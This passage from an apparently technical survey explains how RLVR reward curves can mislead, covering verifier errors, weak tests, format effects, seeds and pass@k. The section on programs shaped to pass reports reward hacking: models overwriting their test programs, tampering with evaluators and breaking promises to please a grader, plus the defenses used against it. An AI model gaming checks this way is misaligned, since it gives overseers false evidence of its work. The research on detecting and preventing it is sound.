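Re-scoring also cannot correct for a format error in a tool call. If a missing brace stopped the code from running, the stored rollout does not show what the model would have done with the result. To estimate that effect, researchers have to repair the call, run it and let the model continue. Changes in format can therefore affect how an agent solves the problem as well as how it reports the answer, and comparing extractors measures only the effect on reporting.

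For repository agents, the closest equivalent to an unreadable answer is a patch that does not apply. Developers could log these failures separately from failed tests to see how much of a gain comes from submitting usable patches more often.

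## When the checker is wrong or is gamed

A verifier can reject correct work, accept wrong work by accident, or accept work that the model has shaped to pass the check without doing the task. GRPO trains on every score as if it were correct, so these errors affect both what the model learns and the reward curve.

The table gives the advantages in groups of eight rollouts, with a reward of 1 for passing and 0 for failing.

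| Group | Passing rollouts | Failing rollouts |
|---|---|---|
| Three correct, no verifier error | 3 correct: +1.29 | 5 wrong: −0.77 |
| Three correct, verifier rejects one of them | 2 correct: +1.73 | 1 correct, 5 wrong: −0.58 |
| Three correct, verifier also accepts a wrong one | 3 correct, 1 wrong: +1.00 | 4 wrong: −1.00 |
| None correct, one games the verifier | 1 gamed: +2.65 | 7 wrong: −0.38 |

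In the second row, the update makes a correct answer less likely. In the third row, a wrong program gets the same advantage as the correct ones. In the last row, the rollout that games the verifier gets the largest advantage possible in a group of eight.

### Correct answers that the verifier rejects

Even when the extractor finds the answer, the verifier can compare it with the answer key incorrectly. A rule-based verifier may treat equivalent answers as different, such as 1/2 and 0.5, or x(x + 1) and x² + x. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) gives the example of "3 hours" and "180 minutes".

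Xin (2026), in *Where the Verifier Fails*, rewrote 4,990 answers without changing their meaning, paired each with the original, and ran the pairs through four widely used verifiers. Each verifier accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the rewrites. Two were configurations of the same library, Math-Verify, yet they gave different results on half of the pairs. The failures rarely came from difficult algebra. With Math-Verify's default settings, 93% came from whitespace and punctuation, such as a period after the answer.

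Models don't write all these variants equally often, so Xin's percentages are not error rates for real training. Gupta and Joshi's (2026) survey of 58 studies, *Checking the Checkers*, cites an audit in *TinyV* (2025) of 226,000 responses that a rule-based verifier had rejected. Of these, 38.5% were correct. *TinyV* lists differences in language, formatting and notation as the most common causes of these wrong rejections.

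Random errors would mostly slow training down. Suppose a verifier rejects 20% of correct answers and accepts 5% of wrong ones. Correct answers then earn 0.80 on average and wrong ones 0.05, so the gap that GRPO learns from shrinks from 1 to 0.75. In general the gap is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

where ρ⁺ is the share of wrong answers that pass and ρ⁻ the share of correct answers that fail. Theory predicts slower learning while J is positive, none at zero, and learning in the wrong direction below zero. In one experiment that Gupta and Joshi describe, researchers flipped the rewards on 40% of the questions, and Qwen2.5-7B still reached 72.0% on MATH-500, compared with 75.9% with correct rewards. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed when they flipped 30%, which the theory does not predict.

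In practice, whether a verifier wrongly rejects a correct answer depends on how the model writes it, so the model can learn to avoid these rejections. Models have learned to put answers in a box to satisfy Math-Verify, and to answer in Chinese when the verifier rejected correct answers in English. The reward curve therefore starts below the true accuracy and can climb as the model changes its notation, like the format gains in the previous section. If the verifier rejects every correct answer to a question, the model learns nothing from that question. In the *TinyV* experiments, correcting wrong rejections raised final accuracy from 51.8% to 54.5%.

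Some teams train only on problems with integer answers, which leave little room for differences in notation. *DAPO* converted its answers to integers. For instance, a problem with the answer (3 + √5)/2 can ask for the sum 3 + 5 + 2 = 10. The model then gets no practice at stating an expression as its answer. Integer answers also don't rule out verifier errors. One verifier in Xin's test allowed a relative error of 0.01%, so it accepted every answer that was off by one when the correct value was 10,000 or more.

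Another remedy is to have a small language model recheck answers that the rule-based checker rejects. In *TinyV*, this added 2.6 to 2.8 points of accuracy and made each training step 6% longer. But language models used as verifiers often accept responses they should reject. In one case that Gupta and Joshi report, the judge tended to approve responses with a stock opening, and 94% of the trained model's outputs became "Thought Process:".

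### Wrong programs that pass weak tests

Test suites usually err in the other direction, by accepting wrong programs. Suppose a program meant to find the largest number in a list starts from zero and keeps any larger number it finds. It passes every test with a positive number in the list and fails when all the numbers are negative. If the suite never tests an all-negative list, the program passes every time the model writes it, so the error doesn't average out over training.

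Zhang (2026), in *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky*, trained Qwen2.5-Coder-1.5B-Instruct with GRPO on 250 short Python exercises, using either the original three or so tests per exercise or about a hundred different, automatically generated ones. Each setup had five runs of 400 steps. The original tests inflated the training reward by 8.4 points but did little harm to the model. On new exercises scored with the larger suite, the model trained on the larger suite was only 0.2 points better.

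A formula in *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) suggests why. Under GRPO, the push toward a behavior in each batch is

Δθ = c × π × Ā

where π is the share of rollouts that show the behavior, Ā is their average advantage and c is a constant of the training set-up. In the third row of the table, the wrong program has the same advantage as the correct ones, but there are three times as many correct ones, so they gain three times as much. A wrong program that passes by luck has no edge over a correct one.

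Zhang's other measurements fit this explanation. The share of rewarded programs that were false positives did not grow during training, and the untrained models already wrote the same wrong programs. But the larger suite also makes mistakes. Of the 2,821 rewarded programs it rejected, an audit confirmed only 48% as wrong. The experiment also covers only small models and easy exercises, so it is weak evidence about long runs with stronger models.

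In *CodeScaler*, Zhu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) give some reason to think that test quality matters more on harder problems. They trained Qwen3-8B-Base with GRPO on 24,000 contest problems with verified tests, and it averaged 37.0% on four coding benchmarks. Training it on a larger synthetic collection with automatically generated tests gave 33.5%. The collections also contain different problems, so the tests may not explain the whole gap.

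Repository tests can also accept incorrect patches. Gupta and Joshi cite an audit of a sample of SWE-bench Verified tasks. For 28.5% of those tasks, an automated attacker found an incorrect patch that passed the tests. Because the attacker was looking for such patches, this figure measures how many test suites are vulnerable. An ordinary agent would pass by accident less often.

### What stricter tests changed in a 32-billion-parameter model

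Zheng, Chambon and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness vs Efficiency*, deliberately weakened the tests. In programming contests, a solution has to be fast as well as correct, and a slow brute-force program may fail only on tests with large inputs. They trained CWM, a 32-billion-parameter coding model from Meta, which could call Python up to six times per problem. In five runs, a program earned the reward by passing every test with an input shorter than a threshold, which ranged from 100 characters to 1 million across the runs. A sixth run used all the tests.

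All six models then wrote programs for the hard problems in LiveCodeBench, a coding benchmark, and had to pass its full test suites.

| Tests used for the reward | Programs over the time or memory limit | The same, without those later found to be wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inputs under 100 characters | 140 | 133 |
| Under 1,000 | 139 | 125 |
| Under 10,000 | 126 | 109 |
| Under 100,000 | 109 | 92 |
| Under 1 million | 99 | 93 |
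| All tests | 89 | 69 |

The last column comes from a recheck in which Zheng and colleagues gave the programs 100 times as much time and asked a language model to judge those that still had not finished.

Stricter tests nearly halved the number of programs that failed only because they were too slow, but the share of problems solved hardly changed. More programs gave wrong answers or crashed, probably because a fast algorithm is harder to write correctly than a brute-force one. In a version of the experiment without tools, repeated with three random seeds, the share of programs that exceeded the limits fell from 17.3% with the 1,000-character threshold to 8.7% with all the tests, while the share that gave wrong answers or crashed rose from 37.5% to 49.0%.

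Slow programs would pass the weakest tests, so a reward curve computed with those tests would be higher than one computed with all the tests, even though the two models solve about the same number of hard problems.

The number of tests matters less than what they contain. An older version of the training problems had more tests but mostly small inputs. After training on it, 28.9% of programs for hard problems exceeded the limits, compared with 15.8% after training on the newer version.

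Zheng and colleagues also moved the strictly trained model's parameters further from the loosely trained model's, in the direction in which the two already differed. On problems that both models solved, the adjusted model's programs ran 1.14 times as fast on average, but larger adjustments produced more wrong answers.

These results come from contest problems, where input size gives a natural scale of test strictness that bugs in software projects lack. Slow programs are also a mild kind of exploitation, since many of them were correct and passed every test when given more time.

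### Programs shaped to pass

Reward hacking means earning reward by satisfying the verifier without doing the intended task. It may exploit the same verifier error that lets a wrong solution pass by accident. The important difference is whether the model can trigger the error reliably on many tasks.

Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment with arithmetic problems that shows this. When the verifier wrongly accepted any response containing the word "python", accuracy fell to 0.6%, compared with 85.6% under a correct verifier. When it wrongly accepted responses that opened with "Certainly", accuracy leveled off at 64.3%. A trigger that worked only half the time didn't cause similar damage, because it gave the model too little advantage. The damage depended on how often the untrained model produced the trigger, multiplied by the advantage the trigger gave, as in the formula above.

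Known hacks in code training include fitting programs to the visible tests, ending the program before the tests run, and changing the test files. In one set of experiments in the survey, eight models could overwrite the program that tested them, and two learned to do so. In another set, researchers first fine-tuned six models on data in which 1.2% of the examples contained hacks. Two of the six started hacking within 100 steps of reinforcement learning, and their real success rate collapsed. In a separate study, Phi-4-mini tampered with its evaluator in 99.9% of rollouts and solved 1.2% of the programming problems.

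Hacking spreads most easily when the model rarely solves the task honestly, as in the last row of the first table. Once all eight rollouts use the hack, only the KL penalty, if any, pulls the model back. The reward curve then looks excellent, rising steeply and then leveling off near the maximum.

Most of these cases come from environments that researchers built to be exploitable, and most of the models in them did not learn to hack. Of the survey's 46 studies that trained a model, 44 used a Qwen model. Gupta and Joshi found audits of the tests that long-running agents face, but no studies of how training against those tests affects the agents.

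In November 2025, MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic published a study of what else a model learns when it learns to hack rewards in production training. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) reports that, in this study, training on overt hacking increased misaligned behavior on prompts unlike those used in training. Inoculation prompting, which changes the training prompt so that the hack no longer conflicts with what the prompt asks for, partly prevented this.

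*Shallow Beliefs* (2026), a follow-up with Llama-3.3-70B, reports that both projects gave the model hints about the available hacks, which is a common objection to the results. The results therefore show what can happen after a model finds a hack, but not how often one would find it unaided. The follow-up used GRPO on 103 programming problems with deliberately wrong tests, which a correct program would normally fail. Some of the models had first trained on about 56,000 documents that presented hacking as compatible with good behavior, but this did not prevent the wider misalignment.

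Zhang points out that a program that passes weak tests by accident involves no cheating. The Anthropic result may therefore not apply to ordinary verifier errors.

### Whether models learn to please the grader

A model can also behave well because it expects the grader to reward good behavior. *Alex Meinke's Shortform* (2026) distinguishes reward hacking from reward-seeking, in which the model reasons about what would earn reward and acts accordingly. A model that considers faking a test result, but solves the task properly because it expects the grader to detect the fake, is reward-seeking without hacking. Its rewards look the same as those of a model that simply does the task.

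Højmark and colleagues, at Apollo Research and OpenAI, fine-tuned two copies of the same model on invented documents to separate its beliefs about the grader's preferences from its beliefs about those of OpenAI's leadership. In one set of documents, the grader rewarded finishing the task, while leadership preferred honesty. In the other set, the preferences were reversed. They then gave both copies a coding task that the models could finish only by breaking an explicit promise.

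They did this with versions of OpenAI's o3 from different points in one reinforcement learning run:

| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader rewarded task completion | Broke it when the grader rewarded honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The late version's behavior depended much more on what it believed the grader preferred. In 14 coding evaluations with harmless preferences, such as which kind of quotation marks to use, the models also increasingly followed the grader's preference as training went on. The models' preferences changed comparatively little when neither party in the documents was a grader.

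This was one run aimed at capabilities, without safety training, so the percentages do not describe the o3 that OpenAI released. The strength of the trend varied between evaluations. The early version also broke its promise less often after either set of documents, probably because both drew attention to honesty. The LessWrong user vigji (2026), in *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, tried the method on Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after RLVR, and did not find the effect. The models differ in many ways, so this doesn't refute the o3 result, but it suggests that RLVR doesn't always produce reward-seeking.

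*Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (van der Weij et al., Apollo Research, 2026) proposes a framework for measuring which training pressures make a trait, such as reward-seeking, more common. The framework predicts that, with the same amount of computation, more varied training favors strategies that work in many environments, including reward-seeking. Suppose training uses 1,000 groups of rollouts, divided evenly among the environments. A trick that works in only one environment can earn reward in 100 groups if there are 10 environments, but in only one group if there are 1,000. Working out what the grader rewards could help in all 1,000 groups in either case.

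*Physics of RL* reaches the same conclusion with a toy mathematical model, but presents it as a hypothesis. The o3 experiment does not test the prediction, because it compared stages of one run and did not vary the range of tasks. In a small simulation with 512 prompts and 16 possible actions for each, *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) found that traits can also become more common without earning reward themselves, if they correlate with actions that do.

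### Defenses and what gets past them

Wang and colleagues built several defenses into their software repair benchmark that training environments can also use. Like the Qwen team, they accept a task only if the verifier scores 0 on the untouched project and 1 on a reference solution. The first check catches tests that pass whatever the agent does, and the second catches tests that reject a correct repair. The second check is especially useful when a language model writes the tests. In one audit that Gupta and Joshi cite, 61.9% of model-written tests wrongly rejected the reference patch.

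A verifier can pass both checks and still accept many wrong solutions. Wang and colleagues therefore also write plausible incorrect repairs that the verifier must reject, though this catches only the mistakes they anticipated. In one task, clearing a date field should remove the selected date, but typing an invalid date should keep it, so the verifier must reject a repair that removes the date in both cases.

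Hiding the tests prevents the agent from reading the expected outputs and copying them into its program. A wrong program can still pass if the tests are too weak. Each time the agent attempts the same task, the reward also gives it a little information about the hidden tests, so over a long training run it could still learn to write programs that fit those tests.

An agent can't edit the evaluator's files if it can't reach them. Wang and colleagues also test the agent's permitted edits in a clean copy of the project, as Amazon does, after rebuilding the application. This discards altered tests and anything else the agent left behind. But the submitted code still runs during testing, and rebuilding doesn't remove code that stops the program before the tests begin. The grader therefore has to confirm that every test ran.

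In one study from the survey, hardening the graders of tool-using agents cut exploits during evaluation from 6.5% to 0.8% of attempts without lowering task success. The study didn't train models against the hardened graders, and training would give a model many more chances to find the remaining exploits.

Zhang's audit can find weak tests before training with little compute. It samples 16 solutions per task from the untrained model and looks for those that pass the original tests but fail a larger suite. The tasks it flagged were largely those on which training later rewarded wrong programs, with a rank correlation of 0.80. It can't find hacks that first appear during training.

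Developers can watch for new hacks by scoring some rollouts with a second, more reliable verifier that does not affect the reward. If the training reward rises while the second score stalls or falls, the model is probably exploiting an error in the first verifier. Training with a reliable verifier on only some steps is of limited help. In the arithmetic experiment, using one on every tenth step meant that runs that would otherwise have plateaued were only delayed. Preventing collapse required using one on every second step, and even then the model kept producing the trigger.

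Better tests do not reveal reward-seeking. A reward-seeking model that expects a strict grader will do the work properly and pass, so its scores don't show what it would do if it expected a lax one.

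## What moves a reward curve besides skill

Each point on a reward curve is the average reward of the rollouts from one training step. It depends on the model and on the tasks used in that step, the temperature (how randomly the model samples its output), the maximum rollout length, and what the reward formula includes. Benchmark scores usually come from different tasks, often with a lower temperature, and count only correct answers, so reward and benchmark scores can change differently even when training is going well.

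Single points on the reward curve are also noisy. Khatri and colleagues used 48 problems per step in many of their runs, with 16 rollouts per problem. If success rates across problems have a standard deviation of 0.35, the average over 48 problems varies by about five percentage points from step to step, even when the model stays the same.

### Splitting a rise into extraction and accuracy

With a reward of 1 for a right answer and 0 for anything else, the average reward is the extraction rate multiplied by the accuracy among extracted answers. Suppose the extraction rate rises from 0.50 to 0.95 during training, and the accuracy among extracted answers rises from 0.40 to 0.42:

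before: 0.50 × 0.40 = 0.20

after: 0.95 × 0.42 = 0.399

The reward has doubled, mostly because the extraction rate rose. Extraction's exact share of the gain depends on which factor is changed first. Changing the extraction rate first adds 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.180, or 90% of the gain. Changing the accuracy first leaves 0.45 × 0.42 = 0.189 for extraction, or 95%. Neither order is more correct, so it is best to report the range.

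This calculation assumes that the newly readable answers are about as good as the old ones, which may be false. Suppose that 50 of 100 rollouts have readable answers at the start, and 20 of those are right. If 40% of the other 50 also contain right answers, making 45 of them readable adds 18 right answers, which is nearly the whole gain. But those rollouts may be unreadable because the model never finished the task. If only 10% of them contain a right answer, making 45 readable adds four or five. The other 15 points or so must then come from better answers, even though the two rates in the calculation are the same.

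Developers can't distinguish these cases from the rates alone, but they can by rescoring the stored early rollouts with a more lenient extractor, as Lyu did to measure the format share.

For a tool-using agent, the expected reward is the product of the call validity rate, the execution rate, the extraction rate and the accuracy if each rollout makes exactly one call and cannot succeed unless that call works. This no longer holds when the agent can retry. If an agent needs one working call and gets three independent tries, each of which runs 70% of the time, at least one runs in 1 − 0.3³ = 97% of rollouts. Raising the execution rate to 90% lifts that to 99.9%, which increases reward by at most 3%, while multiplying the rates would predict a 29% increase.

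Agents do recover like this, as the failed calls in Shang and colleagues' correct rollouts showed. For agents it therefore makes more sense to count rollouts than calls:

average reward = u × r₁ + (1 − u) × r₀

Rollouts can be split by whether they got at least one usable tool result. The share that did is u, their average reward is r₁, and the average reward of the rest is r₀. If u rises while r₁ and r₀ stay constant, the agent is getting more from the tool. Hard tasks complicate this interpretation because they cause both more failed calls and more wrong answers.

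### The early jump from a format reward

Stojanovski, Stanley and colleagues (2025) used GRPO to train Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct on several categories of tasks from *REASONING GYM*, their collection of more than 100 programs that generate reasoning tasks and check the answers. They gave a reward of 1.0 for a right answer and 0.2 for the right format, and plotted the sum. Most of the curves jump at the start, which they attribute at least partly to the model learning the format.

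If accuracy stays at 20% while the share of well-formed responses rises from 10% to 100%, the reward rises from 0.22 to 0.40. Because the format reward can add at most 0.2, a larger rise requires more correct answers or more answers that the extractor can read.

The evaluation tables leave out the format reward. After training on generated mathematics tasks, the Qwen model's score on the MATH benchmark rose from 48.5% to 58.2%, while Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct's rose from 45.1% to 46.2%. A reward curve can also understate how much a model improved. The reward for the games category leveled off early, yet the model trained on games gained 21.8 points on algebra tasks it had never trained on. Some of that gain may come from learning the answer format, if the two categories share one.

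*Chart-RVR* (2025), which trained a model to answer questions about charts, also reports that the format reward reached its maximum very early, while the accuracy reward kept climbing until about step 60,000. Models don't always learn the format so quickly. *WinDOM* (2026) trained a 2-billion-parameter model to locate items on a screen. When the model had no cold start, format errors dominated its early reward, and its accuracy never passed 30%.

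### When the tasks change

Khatri and colleagues permanently drop a problem once the model's pass rate on it reaches 90%. This raised eventual performance on held-out problems, but it lowers the training reward. If the model solves half of its problems 95% of the time and the other half 25% of the time, it averages 60%. After the easy half is dropped, the same model averages 25%. They avoid this distortion by testing the model every 100 steps on 1,000 problems kept out of training.

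A curriculum, which changes the difficulty of tasks during training, can similarly hide progress. Stojanovski and colleagues trained a model to spell words backward. One run began with three-letter words and moved to longer ones whenever performance passed 70% over 20 steps. Such a rule tends to hold the reward near its threshold, so the curve may stay flat while the model masters longer words. A second run sampled all lengths from the start. The curriculum run finished with a higher reward, but the two curves cover different mixtures of word lengths. The curriculum run also did better on a test of 500 held-out examples of all difficulties, which is better evidence than the reward curves.

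Even a real rise in the training solve rate may not carry over to benchmarks. Sancaktar and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on hard programming problems together with easier versions of the same problems. Solve rates on medium and hard training problems were higher than with unrelated problems of matching difficulty, but benchmark scores differed only slightly. When they trained on synthetic problems alone, most of the gain on LiveCodeBench came from its easy problems, and performance on the medium ones fell, a drop that an average over all difficulties hides.

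### Length limits and repeated tasks

A verifier usually counts a rollout as wrong if it hits the length limit before giving an answer. If 12% of rollouts hit the limit and half of those would have ended correctly, a higher limit could raise the success rate by as much as six percentage points without any training. *Learning from Less* (2026) reports that validation reward on graph problems of mixed difficulty stayed negative because the token limit cut off the rollouts.

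A high share of cut-off rollouts can also warn of instability. In Khatri and colleagues' experiments, training typically became unstable when 10% to 15% of rollouts hit the limit, and performance did not recover by itself. Their training recipe, ScaleRL, kept the share below 5% for most of training with an 8-billion-parameter model, partly by interrupting long reasoning with a message that time is up and a request for a final answer. This presumably also raises the extraction rate, so adding such interruptions partway through training could lift the curve too. Giving the model about 32,000 tokens instead of 14,000 slowed early progress but led to better final results, so comparing only the early parts of the two curves would have favored the shorter limit.

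Most long runs also go through the same tasks several times, so part of a rise in reward may come from fitting those particular tasks. Ye, Dang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Implicit Reward Overfitting and the Low-rank Dynamics in RLVR*, compared ordinary GRPO with a restricted version on Countdown, a puzzle in which the model combines numbers to reach a target. Every ten steps, the restricted version kept only the single strongest direction of change in each weight matrix, rescaled to the size of the full change, and discarded the rest.

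With both Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, ordinary GRPO reached a clearly higher training reward but only marginally better test accuracy. Ye and colleagues call this implicit reward overfitting. The result is consistent with that explanation but doesn't prove it, because the repeated cuts may lower the training reward for other reasons. Scoring both final models on old and new puzzles with identical sampling settings would be a cleaner test.

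Held-out tasks from the same collection reveal this kind of overfitting, but they can miss a failure to generalize beyond that collection. In Khatri and colleagues' runs with smaller batches, scores on held-out problems kept improving while scores on outside benchmarks stalled early.

### Differences between seeds

Two runs with the same settings but different random seeds can end with different rewards. In *WinDOM*, the seed determines which 8,000 tasks the program selects, their order and which rollouts the model samples.

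*When Correct Solutions Repeat* (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and a modified version of it, using three seeds for each. The table gives single-attempt accuracy on AIME problems.

| Seed | GRPO | Modified version |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.4% | 8.3% |
| 42 | 7.6% | 8.6% |
| 123 | 8.7% | 8.2% |

Seed 42 was the main experiment. By itself it shows a gain of one point, but the average gain over the three seeds is about 0.1 points. (When each problem got 256 attempts, the modified version led with every seed.)

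Averaging over more problems makes results vary less between runs. In *Bringing Value Models Back* (2026), three GRPO runs scored between 49.5% and 50.2% on average over six benchmarks, but between 24.2% and 26.5% on AIME 2024 alone. Other measurements, such as response length, can vary much more than accuracy. *QLPO* (2026) reports an accuracy of 68.7 ± 0.5% and an average response length of 9,256 ± 1,076 tokens across three GRPO runs of a 7-billion-parameter model.

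The extraction rate may be even less stable. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes three fine-tuning runs of a 35-billion-parameter model that differed only in the seed. The share of responses without the requested answer line ranged from 3% to 41%. Three runs give only a rough idea of the spread; for accuracy, the paper estimates a standard deviation of 4.4 points between seeds, with a 95% interval from 2.3 to 27.7.

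Hard tasks probably increase the variation between seeds. Sancaktar and colleagues found much more of it when training started with hard problems than with medium ones. They explain that early learning on hard problems depends on a few rare successes.

### When the reward rises and tool use gets worse

*SLCA-GRPO* (Zhan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains function-calling agents that finish with a written summary for the user. GRPO gives the calls and the summary the same advantage, so a good summary can reinforce a bad call. In one example, the agent looks up an order's history when it should have checked its status, but still reports the correct delivery time.

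One method Zhan and colleagues tested, ToolPO, gives the tokens of a tool call the sum of two advantages, one for matching the answer key and one for the outcome of the whole rollout. A language model judged whether the outcome was "solved", so training with ToolPO was not strictly RLVR. They measured success separately, by checking whether the calls scored at least 0.9 out of 1 against the answer key.

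| Model trained with ToolPO | What changed during training | Success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct | Judge's reward rose from 0.24 to 0.50 | 0.65 to 0.51 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Valid calls per rollout fell from 1.91 to 0.73 | 0.72 to 0.20 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | Calls per rollout rose from 1.71 to 3.98 | fell to about 0.32 |

The smallest model is the clearest case of a misleading reward curve. The judge's reward doubled, and even the average match with the answer key rose from 0.75 to about 0.84. But success fell, probably because many rollouts scored just below the 0.9 threshold.

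The 7-billion-parameter model lost the correct syntax for tool calls. It wrote more and more opening tags and fewer closing ones, with most of the change between steps 80 and 100. The problem barely showed in its summaries, which the judge scored at 0.61 on average over three runs, compared with 0.63 for a model trained only with supervised fine-tuning. The 8-billion-parameter model kept the correct syntax but made about twice as many calls as the answer key required.

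These traces come from single runs, and the success measure may count a valid alternative set of calls as a failure. The collapse of the 7-billion-parameter model does not seem to be a fluke, however, since its success rate averaged 20.0% over three runs. When Zhan and colleagues replaced the judge with a rule that compares the calls with the answer key, the success rate averaged 77.4%, about the same as GRPO. Some improvement was likely because that rule closely resembles the success measure. But accuracy on the Berkeley leaderboard also rose, from 24.6% to 68.9%, which suggests that the judge's reward caused the collapse.

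SLCA-GRPO gives tool calls only the advantage for calls and the summary only the advantage for the summary. On the 7-billion-parameter model, it reached 79.1%, compared with 76.6% for GRPO with the same rewards.

A bonus for tool calls can increase tool use while accuracy falls. *From Illusion to Intention* (2025) describes a model that was rewarded for zooming in on images. Early in training, it zoomed much more often and its answers became much less accurate.

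### Predicting where the curve will go

Long runs are expensive, so developers would like to predict the end of a curve from its beginning. Khatri and colleagues fit

R(C) = R₀ + (A − R₀) / (1 + (C_mid/C)ᴮ)

where C is the computation spent so far, R₀ the starting score and A the ceiling. C_mid is the amount of computation at which the model has made half of its eventual gain, and B controls how steeply the curve rises. They fit this to accuracy on their 1,000 held-out problems rather than to the training reward. They also leave out roughly the first pass through the data, when scores rise quickly and less predictably.

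For an 8-billion-parameter model, a fit to the first 50,000 GPU-hours gave a ceiling of 0.645, and training up to 100,000 GPU-hours followed the predicted curve closely. A power law, the usual choice for pretraining, gave a ceiling of 1.0 from the same data. Three repeated runs of a smaller experiment suggest an error of about 0.02 in the ceiling.

This is a good result, but doubling the computation was an easier test than it sounds because the curve was nearly flat over that range. With the fitted values (C_mid = 10,909 and B = 1.70), the model had made 93% of its eventual gain by 50,000 GPU-hours and 98% by 100,000.

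Predicting from a steeper part of the curve is harder. Cheng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen3-14B-Base with GRPO, once on mathematics and once on mathematics and code. They fitted benchmark scores from the first 200 steps with the formula above, which has a ceiling, and with a straight line in the logarithm of computation, which has none. The two fits were often almost indistinguishable. When they continued training to step 350, the mathematics run stayed closer to the straight line, while the mixed run flattened as the formula predicted.

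They also prove, in a simplified model of training, that both formulas closely approximate the true curve over a limited range, so a good fit is no evidence that a ceiling exists or where it lies. The runs in *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) were too short to determine the ceiling, so the paper estimated only a local slope, which depends on the part of the run used for the fit.

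Cheng and colleagues' predictions for up to about twice the original computation held up well for mathematics but were unreliable for coding and planning. Fits of this kind also cannot predict a breakdown. In Khatri and colleagues' comparison, the run with ordinary GRPO became unstable after about 6,000 GPU-hours as more rollouts hit the length limit. A fit to the raw training reward would also reflect every change in the tasks, the length limit and the reward formula.

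### What to log beside the reward

The most useful addition is a fixed set of held-out tasks, which developers score at regular intervals with the same prompt, temperature, length limit and extractor. On this set they can record strict and lenient accuracy, and break both down by difficulty. For training rollouts, they can log each part of the reward separately, along with:

- the extraction rate, the call validity rate and the execution rate;
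- the number of calls per rollout and the share of rollouts with at least one usable tool result;
- the response length and the share of rollouts that hit the length limit;
- the difficulty of the sampled tasks and the share of groups with identical rewards;
- the score from a second verifier that doesn't affect training.

Most of these measurements take little extra work because the training program already has the rollouts. Entropy, a common measure of how varied the model's output is, seems less informative. Two of Khatri and colleagues' runs had nearly the same entropy throughout, but one did much better on benchmarks.

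The table lists common patterns and their likeliest explanations. A pattern that appears in only one seed may be chance.

| Pattern | Likeliest explanation |
|---|---|
| The format part of the reward rises and the accuracy part stays flat | The model is learning the required layout |
| The extraction rate and strict accuracy rise, but lenient accuracy stays flat | The extractor can read more of the answers, which are no better than before |
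| The reward jumps or drops when the task set, length limit or formula changes, and held-out accuracy doesn't | The measurement changed and the model did not |
| The reward stays flat while held-out accuracy rises | Harder tasks are replacing the ones the model has solved |
| Accuracy rises on repeated training tasks but not on held-out ones | The model is fitting the particular tasks |
| The reward rises while the second verifier's score stalls or falls | The model is exploiting an error in the first verifier |
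| Calls per rollout rise while accuracy stalls or falls | The reward favors calls that don't help |
| Opening tags outnumber closing tags, or valid calls fall suddenly | The call syntax is breaking down |
| More and more rollouts hit the length limit | The run may be about to become unstable |
| Lenient accuracy on held-out tasks rises at every difficulty and in several seeds | The model is solving more of the tasks |

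## Whether the model can do more or only does it more often

Accuracy on held-out tasks can rise at every difficulty without the model solving any task it couldn't solve before. An agent that goes from solving a task three times in ten to eight times in ten has become much more reliable at a task it could already do. To distinguish new ability from greater reliability, researchers let the model attempt each task many times.

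### Success in any attempt and in every attempt

*pass@k* is the chance that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. *All-k success* is the chance that all k succeed. If each attempt succeeds independently with probability p, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

all-k success = pᵏ

Suppose training raises p from 0.3 to 0.8:

| Success per attempt | pass@8 | All-8 success |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.94 | 0.00007 |
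| 0.8 | 0.999997 | 0.17 |

The agent's pass@8 has barely changed, because at least one of eight attempts nearly always succeeded even before training. But its chance of getting all eight right is now about 2,500 times as high.

The relevant metric depends on how people use the agent. If good tests can identify a working patch, a developer can run the agent eight times and keep a patch that passes. Pass@8 describes what that developer gets, though the developer pays for eight runs. An agent that handles eight similar jobs with no one to catch a failure needs a high all-8 success rate.

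In practice nobody knows p. Researchers run n attempts, count the c successes, and work out what would happen if they drew k of those attempts at random:

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

all-k success = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n, and is zero when k is larger than n. The final score is the average of the results over all tasks.

Pass@1, the average accuracy of a single attempt, can't replace these measures, because two agents can both score 50% on it and still differ on the others. An agent that solves every task half the time has a pass@8 of 99.6% and an all-8 success of 0.4%. If an agent instead always solves half the tasks and never solves the rest, its pass@8 and all-8 success are both 50%.

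### The case that training only sharpens

In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared pass@k before and after RLVR in mathematics, programming and visual reasoning. They used published models based on Qwen2.5 and Llama, and gave each base model and its RLVR-trained version the same prompts.

With one attempt per problem (k = 1), the trained models solved more problems than the base models. As k grew into the tens or hundreds, the base models caught up and then overtook them. On Minerva, a set of science and mathematics problems, a 32-billion-parameter base model led its trained version by about nine points at k = 128. In the researchers' own training runs, accuracy on the training problems rose from 26.1% to 42.5%, while the share of those problems solved at least once in 256 attempts (pass@256) fell.

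On AIME 2024, the base model could solve nearly every problem that the trained model could. Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model choose good solutions more often but doesn't give it new ones. Other researchers call this *sharpening*. A small test by Du and colleagues also supports this conclusion. Within 64 attempts, the untrained model solved every problem that training had apparently enabled it to solve.

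The update rule makes sharpening plausible. A problem with no correct rollout provides no learning signal in GRPO, and *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) points out that a model would have to start solving these problems to extend its range.

Sharpening alone would leave pass@256 unchanged. It falls only if training makes some rare solutions even rarer, and a small absolute drop in their probability is enough. If the success rate on a hard problem drops from 2% to 0.2%, its pass@256 drops from 99% to 40%, while accuracy on that problem changes by less than two percentage points.

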